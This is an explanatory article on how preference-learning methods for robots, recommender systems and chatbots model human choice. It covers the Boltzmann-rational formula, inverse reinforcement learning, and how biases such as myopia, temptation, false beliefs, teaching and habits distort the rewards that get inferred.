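# Assumptions about human rationality in preference learning for robots, recommender systems and chatbots

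## How a system infers what people want from what they choose

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers what people want from what they do. A robot arm can learn how to carry a cup when a person guides it through the motion or pushes it when it comes too close. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article on a platform, learns from clicks. Chatbot developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, then train the chatbot to give the kind of answer people choose. Each of these kinds of behaviour is a feedback channel.

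To infer what someone wants from a push or a click, a designer has to assume something about how people's behaviour follows from their preferences. This assumption is called the human model. Most methods assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. This is convenient and has a long history in psychology and economics, but people also deviate from it, often in regular ways, and the system can then learn the wrong preferences.

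### Why designers infer rewards instead of writing them down

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how much the person wants it. In a board game, the designer can write the rule down as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Writing one for a self-driving car is harder, because someone would have to put numbers on the trade-off between distance to other cars, the speed limit and getting to the destination (Milli, 2022, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*). Many people who drive well could not produce those numbers.

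*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a smaller case, in which a simulated robot arm had to balance efficient motion against its distance from a table and from a person. One hand-set weighting of these goals produced good motions in two training set-ups, but so did many other weightings. In two new set-ups, those other weightings produced very different motions, some of them too close to the person. A reward function that passes the tests its designer thought of may therefore still be wrong.

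Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot infers a reward function from people's behaviour using a wrong model of people, it may end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

The following terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect reward. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the arm and the cup are. An action is what the person or robot does next. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. In the usual set-up, which *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lays out, each step earns some reward and the trajectory's reward is the sum, with later steps counting for less. The discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less. A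 reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.3 at a discount factor of 0.9, 1.25 at 0.5 and nothing at 0.

Discounting of future benefits is part of the human model. When someone takes a small benefit now over a larger one later, the learner (the program that does the inferring) cannot infer from that choice alone whether the person cares little about the later benefit or discounts steeply.

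### The noisy-rational formula

Call the options that the learner assumes the person was choosing among the choice set. The noisy-rational model, which most researchers call Boltzmann-rational after a formula in physics, gives the probability that the person picks option c:

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in the choice set)

exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator grows exponentially with an option's reward, so the person is more likely to choose options with higher rewards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0, rewards have no effect and the person chooses at random. As β grows toward infinity, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

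With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters. If the better option's reward is higher by 1, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. A smaller gap brings the choice closer to a coin toss, so at β = 1 a gap of 0.1 leads the person to pick the better option just 52% of the time. Researchers call this two-option case the Bradley-Terry model, and developers use it to turn people's ratings of chatbot answers into scores. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) says the model captures people's tendency to err more when the options are close but misses other features of human decisions.

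Suppose the observer sees only the choices, and the person picks the better option 73% of the time. A gap of 1 with β = 1 fits, but so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 2, or a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. β and the gap enter the formula only as a product, so no number of choices can separate them. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) concludes that it is meaningless to talk about the "right" β until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. Econometricians set the parameter to 1 and estimate the rest, but *Derivation of the logit model* (Bierlaire) notes that the parameter still exists even though nobody can estimate it, and that this matters when applying the model in a particular setting.

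### Running the formula backwards

The formula goes from rewards to choices. Learning needs the other direction, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

new belief in a reward function ∝ old belief in it × probability of the observed choice if it were true

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the learner then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, a setting similar to one Jeon and colleagues use as an illustration. The learner considers two candidate reward functions. Under "spare the rug", going round the rug scores 1 more than crossing it; under "be quick", the reverse is true. The learner initially gives the two equal probability. The person then steers the robot round the rug.

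With β = 1, "spare the rug" gives the detour a probability of 73% and "be quick" gives it 27%, so belief in "spare the rug" rises from 50% to 73%. A second detour raises it to 88%. With β = 3, one detour would have raised it to 95% and two to 99.8%. β therefore sets how much each choice counts as evidence, and setting it too high for the rewards in question makes the learner treat slips as strong evidence of what the person wants. If β is infinite, each choice becomes a hard constraint. The learner rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better, so a single slip can permanently eliminate the true one.

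Real problems have far more than two candidate reward functions, so the full calculation is often infeasible. Engineers either approximate it or look only for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. In recent systems, that function is usually a neural network.

### Every channel as a choice from a set

Bayes' rule requires a probability for whatever the person did, and it is not obvious how to assign one to an action such as a shove. Jeon and colleagues proposed a general method called reward-rational choice. The designer specifies the set of options from which the person chose, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice, and a mapping from each option to something the reward function can score, usually a robot trajectory. The noisy-rational formula then applies unchanged.

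Their example of switching a robot off shows how the recipe works. The person could press the button or leave it alone. Pressing it maps to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone maps to whatever the robot was about to do. Pressing the button therefore amounts to choosing the first trajectory over the second, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than doing nothing.

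The table applies the recipe to four channels. The entries for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons follow Jeon and colleagues. The last row extends the recipe to clicks, which they did not cover, though they intended the recipe to apply to new kinds of feedback too.

| Channel | Options the learner assumes | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
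| Physical correction | Every displacement the person could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new point, with the same start and end |
| Comparison | The two trajectories, or two answers, on offer | The trajectory or answer itself |
| Click | The items on the screen, and passing over all of them | What the user gets from opening the item |

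How much a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. Suppose a robot's possible reward functions concern three things: staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path round it, and both end at the goal, their choice can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the path round the rug also rules out reward functions on which the goal is bad, because the person could have led the robot anywhere and chose to lead it to the goal. A correction gives similar information to a demonstration about the rug but none about the goal, because every altered version of the planned path still ends there.

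When people compare options, they see the whole choice set, but for the other feedback channels the designer has to imagine it. Imagining the set is very useful because a single demonstration then counts as a choice among thousands of trajectories that nobody had to list. However, the imagined set may be wrong, and Jeon and colleagues note that the inference may then suffer.

Clicks make it hard to identify the options a user considered and to map each option to a reward. The platform knows which items it displayed, but not necessarily which ones the user noticed. The mapping is hard because a person clicks on a headline, while any reward comes from the article. Platforms commonly treat clicks, likes and replies as the objective. Milli argues that they should instead treat these behaviours as evidence of what users value, but doubts that anyone can model all of them as rational choices.

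### Where the formula comes from

The formula builds on a 1959 proposal by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that each option has a positive desirability and that a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains how this leads to the noisy-rational model in robotics, where the options are trajectories and the desirability of each is the exponential of its reward. Economists call the same expression the multinomial logit, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

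The economists' version goes back to Daniel McFadden, who wanted to know what would happen if a city rerouted a bus line. McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine that the proposal in 1971 was to forecast travel from the choices of individual travellers instead of from totals for whole traffic zones. His theory, published in 1974, explains the randomness in choices differently from Luce's. Psychologists treat individual choice as itself random, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). McFadden assumes that travellers always choose the option they like best, but that the analyst can't see part of their taste and treats that part as random. If the unseen parts are independent of each other and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the shares of travellers who choose each option follow the logit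 formula.

Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so a learner can use the formula without choosing between them, but the person who interprets the result has to choose. If 27% of people pick the option with the lower score, then on Luce's account, as reward learning uses it, they may have made a mistake. On McFadden's account, they may have made no mistake and wanted something the analyst failed to measure.

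Jeon and colleagues offer a third route to the noisy-rational formula, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the modeller knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. To avoid assuming anything else, the modeller takes the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread pattern with that average shortfall. By a standard result, the logarithm of each option's probability then rises in a straight line with its reward. This is the noisy-rational formula, and β is the slope. Each average shortfall corresponds to one β. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, 0.05 gives β = 3, and 0.5 gives β = 0. A larger shortfall gives a negative β, which means the person picks the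 worse option more often than not.

This is a good argument for using the formula as a default when the modeller has no other information, but it is weaker as an argument about people. Simon's satisficer takes an option above some threshold, whereas the derivation fixes only an average. The entropy step also assumes that the errors have no pattern, because the modeller has not been told of one. The 2020 paper called satisficing and Boltzmann rationality equivalent. Milli reprinted the derivation two years later with a more cautious conclusion, that the formula is the maximum-entropy description of a person who falls short by ε.

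### Independence of alternatives, and the red bus

All versions of the formula share a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options are added to the choice set or removed from it.

Pitis shows that this property nearly fixes the formula by itself. The argument assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the gap in their rewards, and that better options are likelier to be chosen. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, while the reward gap from a to c is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The function that turns gaps into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. The argument needs a third option because with only two there are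 no odds to multiply together, and any increasing function would satisfy the axiom. The exponential form is therefore a natural choice for pairwise ratings, but independence does not require it. Pitis also offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent ought to choose, which does not establish that people follow them.

The economist Gerard Debreu saw in 1960 that the odds between two options often change when a third is added. In the standard version of his example, a traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus the other half. The city then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. A formula that keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even, and treats the two buses as equally good, must give each option a third, so the car's share falls from 50% to 33%. But a traveller who does not care about colour would still drive half the time and split the rest between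 the buses. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) traces the problem to options that share attributes, which compete with one another more than with other options.

Trajectories have many near-duplicates, like the red buses, since any path across a room has countless others that differ from it by a centimetre. Bobu and colleagues tested how such duplicates affect people's choices in an online study. One group saw two equally short paths round an obstacle, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, each much like the original right-hand one. Given the first group's choices, the formula predicts that 23% of the second group would choose the left path, but 41% did. The second group had 37 people, too few to distinguish a small drop from no drop, but chance would not readily explain the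 gap between 41% and 23%.

A learner infers rewards from choices, so errors in the formula lead it to infer the wrong rewards. When applied to the second group's choices, the formula implies that the left path's reward is about 0.7 higher than the average right-hand path's (with β = 1), even though the first group had, if anything, leaned slightly to the right. The same problem can occur with text. Pitis describes eleven equally good chatbot answers, ten of which paraphrase one another, and the formula gives those ten a combined share of 91%.

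### Six ways to depart from the model

Someone who would like to keep the rug clean may steer the robot straight across it. People can violate the human model in this way for different reasons.

Perhaps the choice was a slip, or random error, which is the only departure from rationality that the formula allows for. Random error does little lasting harm because the person still takes the way round more often than not, so the learner's belief moves toward the truth as choices accumulate.

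The person may instead have noticed the seconds saved and not thought about the cleaning afterwards. This is myopic choice, which gives later consequences too little weight or none. Unlike a slip, it biases choices in the same direction each time. Suppose it leads the person to send the robot across the rug in 12 of 20 trials. With the two candidate reward functions from before and β = 1, the learner becomes 98% sure that the person wants speed. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces that to 88%, but with 50 trials at the same rate it rises above 99%. With a lower β, the learner needs more trials but still reaches the wrong answer.

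A third possibility is that the person wrongly believed the robot's wheels were clean. The noisy-rational formula puts the true reward of each option into the exponent, which assumes that people know the rewards but do not reliably act on them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption for people who are still finding out what they like. It models them as acting on a current estimate of the rewards that approaches the true values over time. Their early choices therefore reveal the estimate, which may be far from accurate.

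Temptation differs from myopia and false belief because the person knows what will happen and, on reflection, minds it, but gives in because the tempting option is available. Their choices then stop matching their reflective preference, which is what they would want for themselves on reflection. Milli studied an economic model in which people can restrict their own options in advance, like a dieter who keeps no biscuits in the house, and found that a learner that ignores temptation cannot recover the preferences people had before they were tempted.

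People may act differently when they are deliberately teaching a robot. Someone who wants the robot to notice a rug may take a much wider detour around it than they otherwise would, and a robot that treats the detour as ordinary behaviour will overestimate how much the rug matters. Milli found that the obvious remedy, assuming that people teach, was less robust than the ordinary assumption that they simply pursue reward, even when they were in fact teaching.

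Finally, the learner may have assumed the wrong choice set. For example, a chair may have blocked the way round without appearing on the robot's map. In that case, the mistake is entirely the learner's. The same problem can occur even when the map is complete. If the choice set is every possible trajectory, a computer has to work with a finite sample of them, and Bobu and colleagues caution that how engineers draw that sample can significantly change the inferred reward.

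## Demonstrations: assuming the person plans ahead and knows the task

A robot can copy a demonstration, which engineers call behaviour cloning, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the demonstration and then plan its own motion. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the two methods using a driver who turns right at a particular junction. A robot that copies the turn learns about that junction, whereas one that infers the driver's goal can apply that goal elsewhere.

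A demonstration is a sequence of choices, each of which depends on what the person expected to happen next. To interpret these choices, the learner must make assumptions about how far ahead the person plans, what they believe about the task, and how often they make mistakes.

### Two ways to infer the reward function

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for reward functions that would make it so. There are always many, including one that scores every outcome the same, which makes any behaviour optimal. Later methods use probabilities instead, which lets them allow for mistakes and rank the remaining reward functions.

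One such method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). In the version that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) set out in *Showing versus Doing*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take a candidate reward function and compute the value of each action in each state. This is the reward the action earns immediately plus the discounted reward of everything that follows if the person acts as well as possible from then on.
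2. Put these values into the noisy-rational formula to get the probability of each action in each state.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the actions the person took. The product is the probability of the whole demonstration under that candidate.
4. Do the same for every other candidate and apply Bayes' rule.

The first step relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

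value of a state = the maximum, over actions, of the average of (reward now + discount factor × value of the next state)

The average is over the places the action might lead. A computer starts with a guess at the values, uses them to compute the right-hand side, and repeats the computation with the resulting values until they stop changing. Each repetition is called a Bellman update.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the noisy-rational formula to whole trajectories instead of single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for records of real driving, which they described as noisy and imperfect. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × its total reward), so normalizing it requires summing this exponential over every trajectory the person could have taken. With four possible moves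 at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion trajectories.

The computer doesn't have to list every possible sequence of actions, because it can work backwards from the end with a "soft" Bellman equation. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses this equation, which replaces the maximum over action values with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the ordinary equation values the state at 1 and the soft one at 1.31. The learner then alternates between predicting how a person would behave under its current reward function and adjusting that function to bring the predicted behaviour closer to the demonstrations.

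### What the calculation takes for granted

Both methods compute values using the true effects of each action. Ramachandran and Amir define the problem as learning rewards "given the dynamics of the system", meaning the rules for what each action leads to. The calculation assumes that the person also knows these rules, discounts the future at the rate the designer chose, and has considered every possible continuation. Lowering β does not relax any of these assumptions, because it changes only how reliably the person acts on the values.

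Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 5 three steps later, and has a discount factor of 0.5 per step. The later reward is worth 5 × 0.5³ = 0.625 to them now, so they take the 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 thinks a reward of R three steps later is worth 0.9³ × R = 0.729 × R to the person now. Since the person turned down the later reward, the observer concludes that 0.729 × R is at most 1, so R is at most 1.37.

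Allowing for random error does not help. If the person chooses noisily with β = 1, they take the early reward 59% of the time. An observer who knows β and sees many such choices can correctly infer that the two options differ in value by 0.375. But if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, they will conclude that the later reward is worth 0.86, less than the early one. A robot with this belief that could fetch either reward in the same time would bring the reward worth 1 instead of the one worth 5. The observer would have no warning of the mistake, because the wrong reward function predicts exactly the same 59%.

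The opposite error, assuming that a person is less patient than they are, makes the observer overestimate the reward. If someone with a discount factor of 0.9 waits for the reward of 5, an observer who assumes a factor of 0.5 concludes that the reward must be worth at least 8.

### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of mistakes like these across a range of biases. They used only simulated people, partly because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a real person, who probably has several. Experimenters also have no independent record of what a real person wants, so they could not check the learner's answer without making their own assumptions about how that person's behaviour or statements reflect their preferences.

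The researchers created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman update.

| Part of the update | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Where actions lead | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is, or, at low settings, treats all outcomes as about equally likely |
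| Where actions lead | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Size of the reward | Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and may weigh losses more heavily |
| Adding up rewards | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Steep discounting | Uses too low a discount factor |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores the rest |
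| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply over the near future and gently over the far future |

Chan and colleagues first generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation could not cause errors. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and a learner that keeps its initial beliefs scores 4.16.

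When the learner assumed noisy rationality but the person had a different bias, inference became much worse. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior beliefs, because the wrong model moved them away from the truth, as with the myopic choices about the rug. Inference also varied between biases when the learner had the right model, but those differences were far smaller than the harm from using the wrong one.

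In one small gridworld, for example, a simulated person moves one square at a time across a map with holes and two rewards, one near the top and one near the bottom. A person who looks at most four steps ahead does not consider the top reward, so they walk to the bottom one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one, although the person never compared them.

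The learner did not need a perfect model of the person's short-sightedness to avoid this. In many cases, it did better assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength than assuming noisy rationality. It also did better when it mistook a short horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect rationality

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner knew a person's exact bias, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the learner learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. The advantage of learning from biased people grew with longer demonstrations. At 30 steps, the best results came from an optimistic person, followed by one with a low illusion-of-control setting, who treated the possible outcomes of an action as almost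 equally likely.

These comparisons show only that a bias can help inference, because they use the best setting of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

A perfectly rational person may do the same thing under many reward functions. In the gridworld, a rational person goes round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other, nearer reward is 1 or 0. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward when it is 1 but not when it is 0, so their behaviour distinguishes the two cases.

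Random error can have the same effect. Chan and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, one worth 0 and the other worth an unknown positive whole number. A perfectly rational person always takes the positive one, so their choices reveal nothing about its size. A noisy person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so a learner can infer the number from the frequency. The proof assumes that the learner knows these frequencies exactly. Distinguishing a reward of 9 from a reward of 10 would take tens of thousands of choices, because the person almost never errs in either case.

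The researchers also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. Four candidate reward functions differed in how much they penalized departing from a target speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carried out the first step and then planned again, and the learner knew which horizon the driver used. The table's first column of results shows the geometric average of the probability that approximate Bayesian inference gave to the true reward function. The other two columns come from a method that returns a single best estimate.

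| Steps planned ahead | Probability given to the true reward function (25% before learning) | Similarity of estimated and true rewards (1 = same direction) | Performance when driving by the estimate (1 = optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars under all four reward functions, and the Bayesian learner learned almost nothing. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver who cared enough about speed overtook the front car by going off the road, which revealed the preference. The researchers started the single-estimate method's search at the true reward weights to keep it from getting stuck, which gave it an advantage. The test also compared only more and less short-sighted drivers and included no perfectly rational one.

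Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose. Nobody in their study tried this, and the benefit would depend on people's behaviour closely matching the learner's model.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that infers a person's preferences together with their beliefs and biases. The learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of d days might divide the value of a reward by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because it reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay.

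The learner considers both naive hyperbolic discounters, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, and sophisticated ones, who do. In one example, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Naive discounting explains her route, because a naive discounter can prefer the café until the doughnuts are close. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

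Evans and colleagues gave their learner three episodes in which the same agent chose the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's long route to the café once. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the long route as random error.

The researchers then asked people to interpret the same kind of behaviour. When 120 participants had seen the agent choose the café before and knew that its beliefs were accurate, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Of 50 participants who saw the three episodes, 54% (margin of error 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. This is close to the learner's 59%, but it does not rule out an even split.

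These participants judged a fictional agent, so the experiments test whether the learner's inferences seem sensible to people, not whether it can recover anyone's actual preferences. They also show that one path can have several explanations. When participants did not know what Beth believed, some said she was heading to a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open. A learner that allows for both temptation and false beliefs may need many observations to tell them apart.

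Reddy and colleagues studied false beliefs in twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could infer the game physics under which each player's actions would have been close to optimal. The inferred physics ran slower than the real game, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity.

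The researchers then used the inferred physics to assist the players. The program worked out where the player's action would have taken the craft under those physics, and chose whatever action would take it there in the real game. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Asked how strongly they agreed that the game did what they intended, they gave an average rating of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, up from 2.75 without assistance.

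Players may have had false beliefs about the physics, but slow reactions could produce some of the same results. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to use. In any of these cases, a learner that assumes accurate planning would misinterpret the player's actions.

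Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only with simulated users in a gridworld, not in the Lunar Lander study. Standard maximum-entropy inference failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs, but it succeeded when the researchers first estimated those beliefs from tasks with known rewards. They needed several such tasks, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour on a single task. Inferring rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

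### People who demonstrate in order to teach

Ho and colleagues compared people teaching a task with people just doing it, in a game where some coloured tiles took away points. All 60 participants knew which colours were safe. Half played only for their own points, and the other half also earned the points of a learner who would watch them and then play on a different board.

People who were teaching visited more of the safe colours and often walked back and forth over them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just playing. This would look like a mistake if they were trying to play efficiently, but it is useful to a learner. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the people who were teaching than from those who were just playing, even though it assumed that everyone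 was just playing.

It seems natural to go further and have the robot assume that the person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares this assumption with the assumption that people are literal, meaning that they just pursue reward. A literal robot assumes that people are literal. A pedagogic person chooses demonstrations that inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people are pedagogic.

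One of their examples concerns a robot that does not know whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out considering both possibilities equally likely, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot becomes certain, because it assumes the person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. The pedagogic robot is wrong if the person was literal and grass is allowed. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person reaches the right conclusion but with too little confidence.

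Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. By definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot help. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

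On the data from the coloured-tile game, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot, even with the people who were teaching. The theory had predicted that the pedagogic robot would do better with those people, but the literal robot had a slight lead, too small to be statistically significant. The experimenters had set the value of each tile, so the inferred rewards could be checked against the ones people were given, which is rarely possible with human data.

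Part of the explanation is that some people asked to teach did not teach as the model predicted. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in these simulations, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. The proposal that people should demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose faces the same difficulty, because it also relies on them following a particular model.

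Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of how people teach did not help either. Milli and Dragan explain why better predictions of behaviour can come with worse inferences about rewards. Their counterexample has two equally likely reward functions, X and Y, and three kinds of behaviour, which could be detours, pauses and shortcuts. Nine demonstrations contain the following:

- People who want X make two detours and one pause.
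- People who want Y make two pauses and four shortcuts.

Two models of human behaviour make the same predictions about people who want X. For people who want Y, the accurate model gives pauses a probability of 1/3 and shortcuts 2/3, which matches the data, and the inaccurate model reverses these probabilities. The nine demonstrations are four times as probable under the accurate model. Under both models, only people who want X take detours and only people who want Y take shortcuts, so only the pauses leave any doubt about what a person wants. Under the accurate model, a pause is equally likely from someone who wants X and someone who wants Y. Under the inaccurate model, it is twice as likely from someone who wants Y, and two of the three pauses do come from people who want Y. The inaccurate model therefore gives the true reward functions a higher probability overall.

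### Errors that repeat

The noisy-rational model treats each error as independent of the last, but people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the learner knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first.

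A learner that does not know what a person wants can mistake a habit for strong evidence. Suppose it is choosing between two reward functions, one that favours route A by 1 and one that favours route B by 1. With β = 1, if the person walks route A four times and the learner treats each walk as an independent choice, it becomes 98% sure that the person prefers A. If the person picked the route on the first day and then stopped thinking about it, the four walks reflect a single decision, and 73% would be more reasonable.

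Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to policies instead of trajectories. The probability that a person has a given policy is proportional to exp(β × the reward that policy earns on average). Policies that earn more reward are still more likely, but the person's past actions help predict their future ones, because they all come from the same policy. If the person has taken route A for four days, the model predicts that they will take it again.

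They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the noisy-rational model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did almost as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other people, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

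The researchers knew the goal of the game, so they tested prediction, not reward inference. They argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot infer an unknown reward from behaviour. The noisy-rational model's failure in Overcooked is good reason to distrust it in similar tasks. But Milli and Dragan's counterexample shows that predicting behaviour well does not guarantee inferring rewards well, and Laidlaw and Dragan left testing their own model's reward inference to future work.

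### Demonstrators who are still learning

Habits make behaviour more consistent than the noisy-rational model predicts, and learning makes it change over time. Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that a person's beliefs about the task stay fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer when the person is still finding out which actions are rewarding. The observer sees the person's actions but not the resulting rewards.

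What an observer can infer from someone who is still learning depends on how that person learns. Suppose we know only that their average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the best action well enough by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. But no method is guaranteed to recover the values of the other actions. For example, someone who always picks the same film may like every film equally or may enjoy only that one.

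The observer can learn more if the person keeps making noisy-rational errors while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. To estimate the difference in reward between two actions, the observer counts how often the person has taken each, subtracts the logarithm of one frequency from that of the other, and divides by β.

The person's early choices, made with poor estimates, distort these frequencies, but their influence fades. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error falls roughly in proportion to one over that square root, so a hundred times as many choices reduce it about tenfold. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely takes some actions, because the observer has little evidence about how bad those actions are.

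These results are mathematical and involve no human or simulated demonstrators. They also hold only if the person's estimates converge on the true rewards, so they do not cover someone who still holds a mistaken belief after practice.

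## Physical corrections: assuming each push stands on its own

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person plans to the end of the task. By contrast, methods that learn from pushes on a robot arm usually treat each push as an improvement in its own right, unconnected to the pushes before and after it. A person who uses one push to prepare for the next is looking further ahead than these methods assume.

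Engineers long treated pushes as disturbances. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, a robot arm behaves like a spring: it gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward function the robot should have had. The method builds on papers that the same four researchers published in 2017 and 2018.

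### From a push to new weights

The reward function in this method is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a path, such as how close a cup stays to the table or how far it tilts. The designer supplies the features and the robot has to learn the weights. It responds to a push in four steps:

1. Bend the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and take the result to be the path the person wanted.
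2. Compute the features of the bent path and of the planned path.
3. Move the weights by the difference: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path). The number α sets the size of the step.
4. Plan a new path with the new weights and follow it until the next push.

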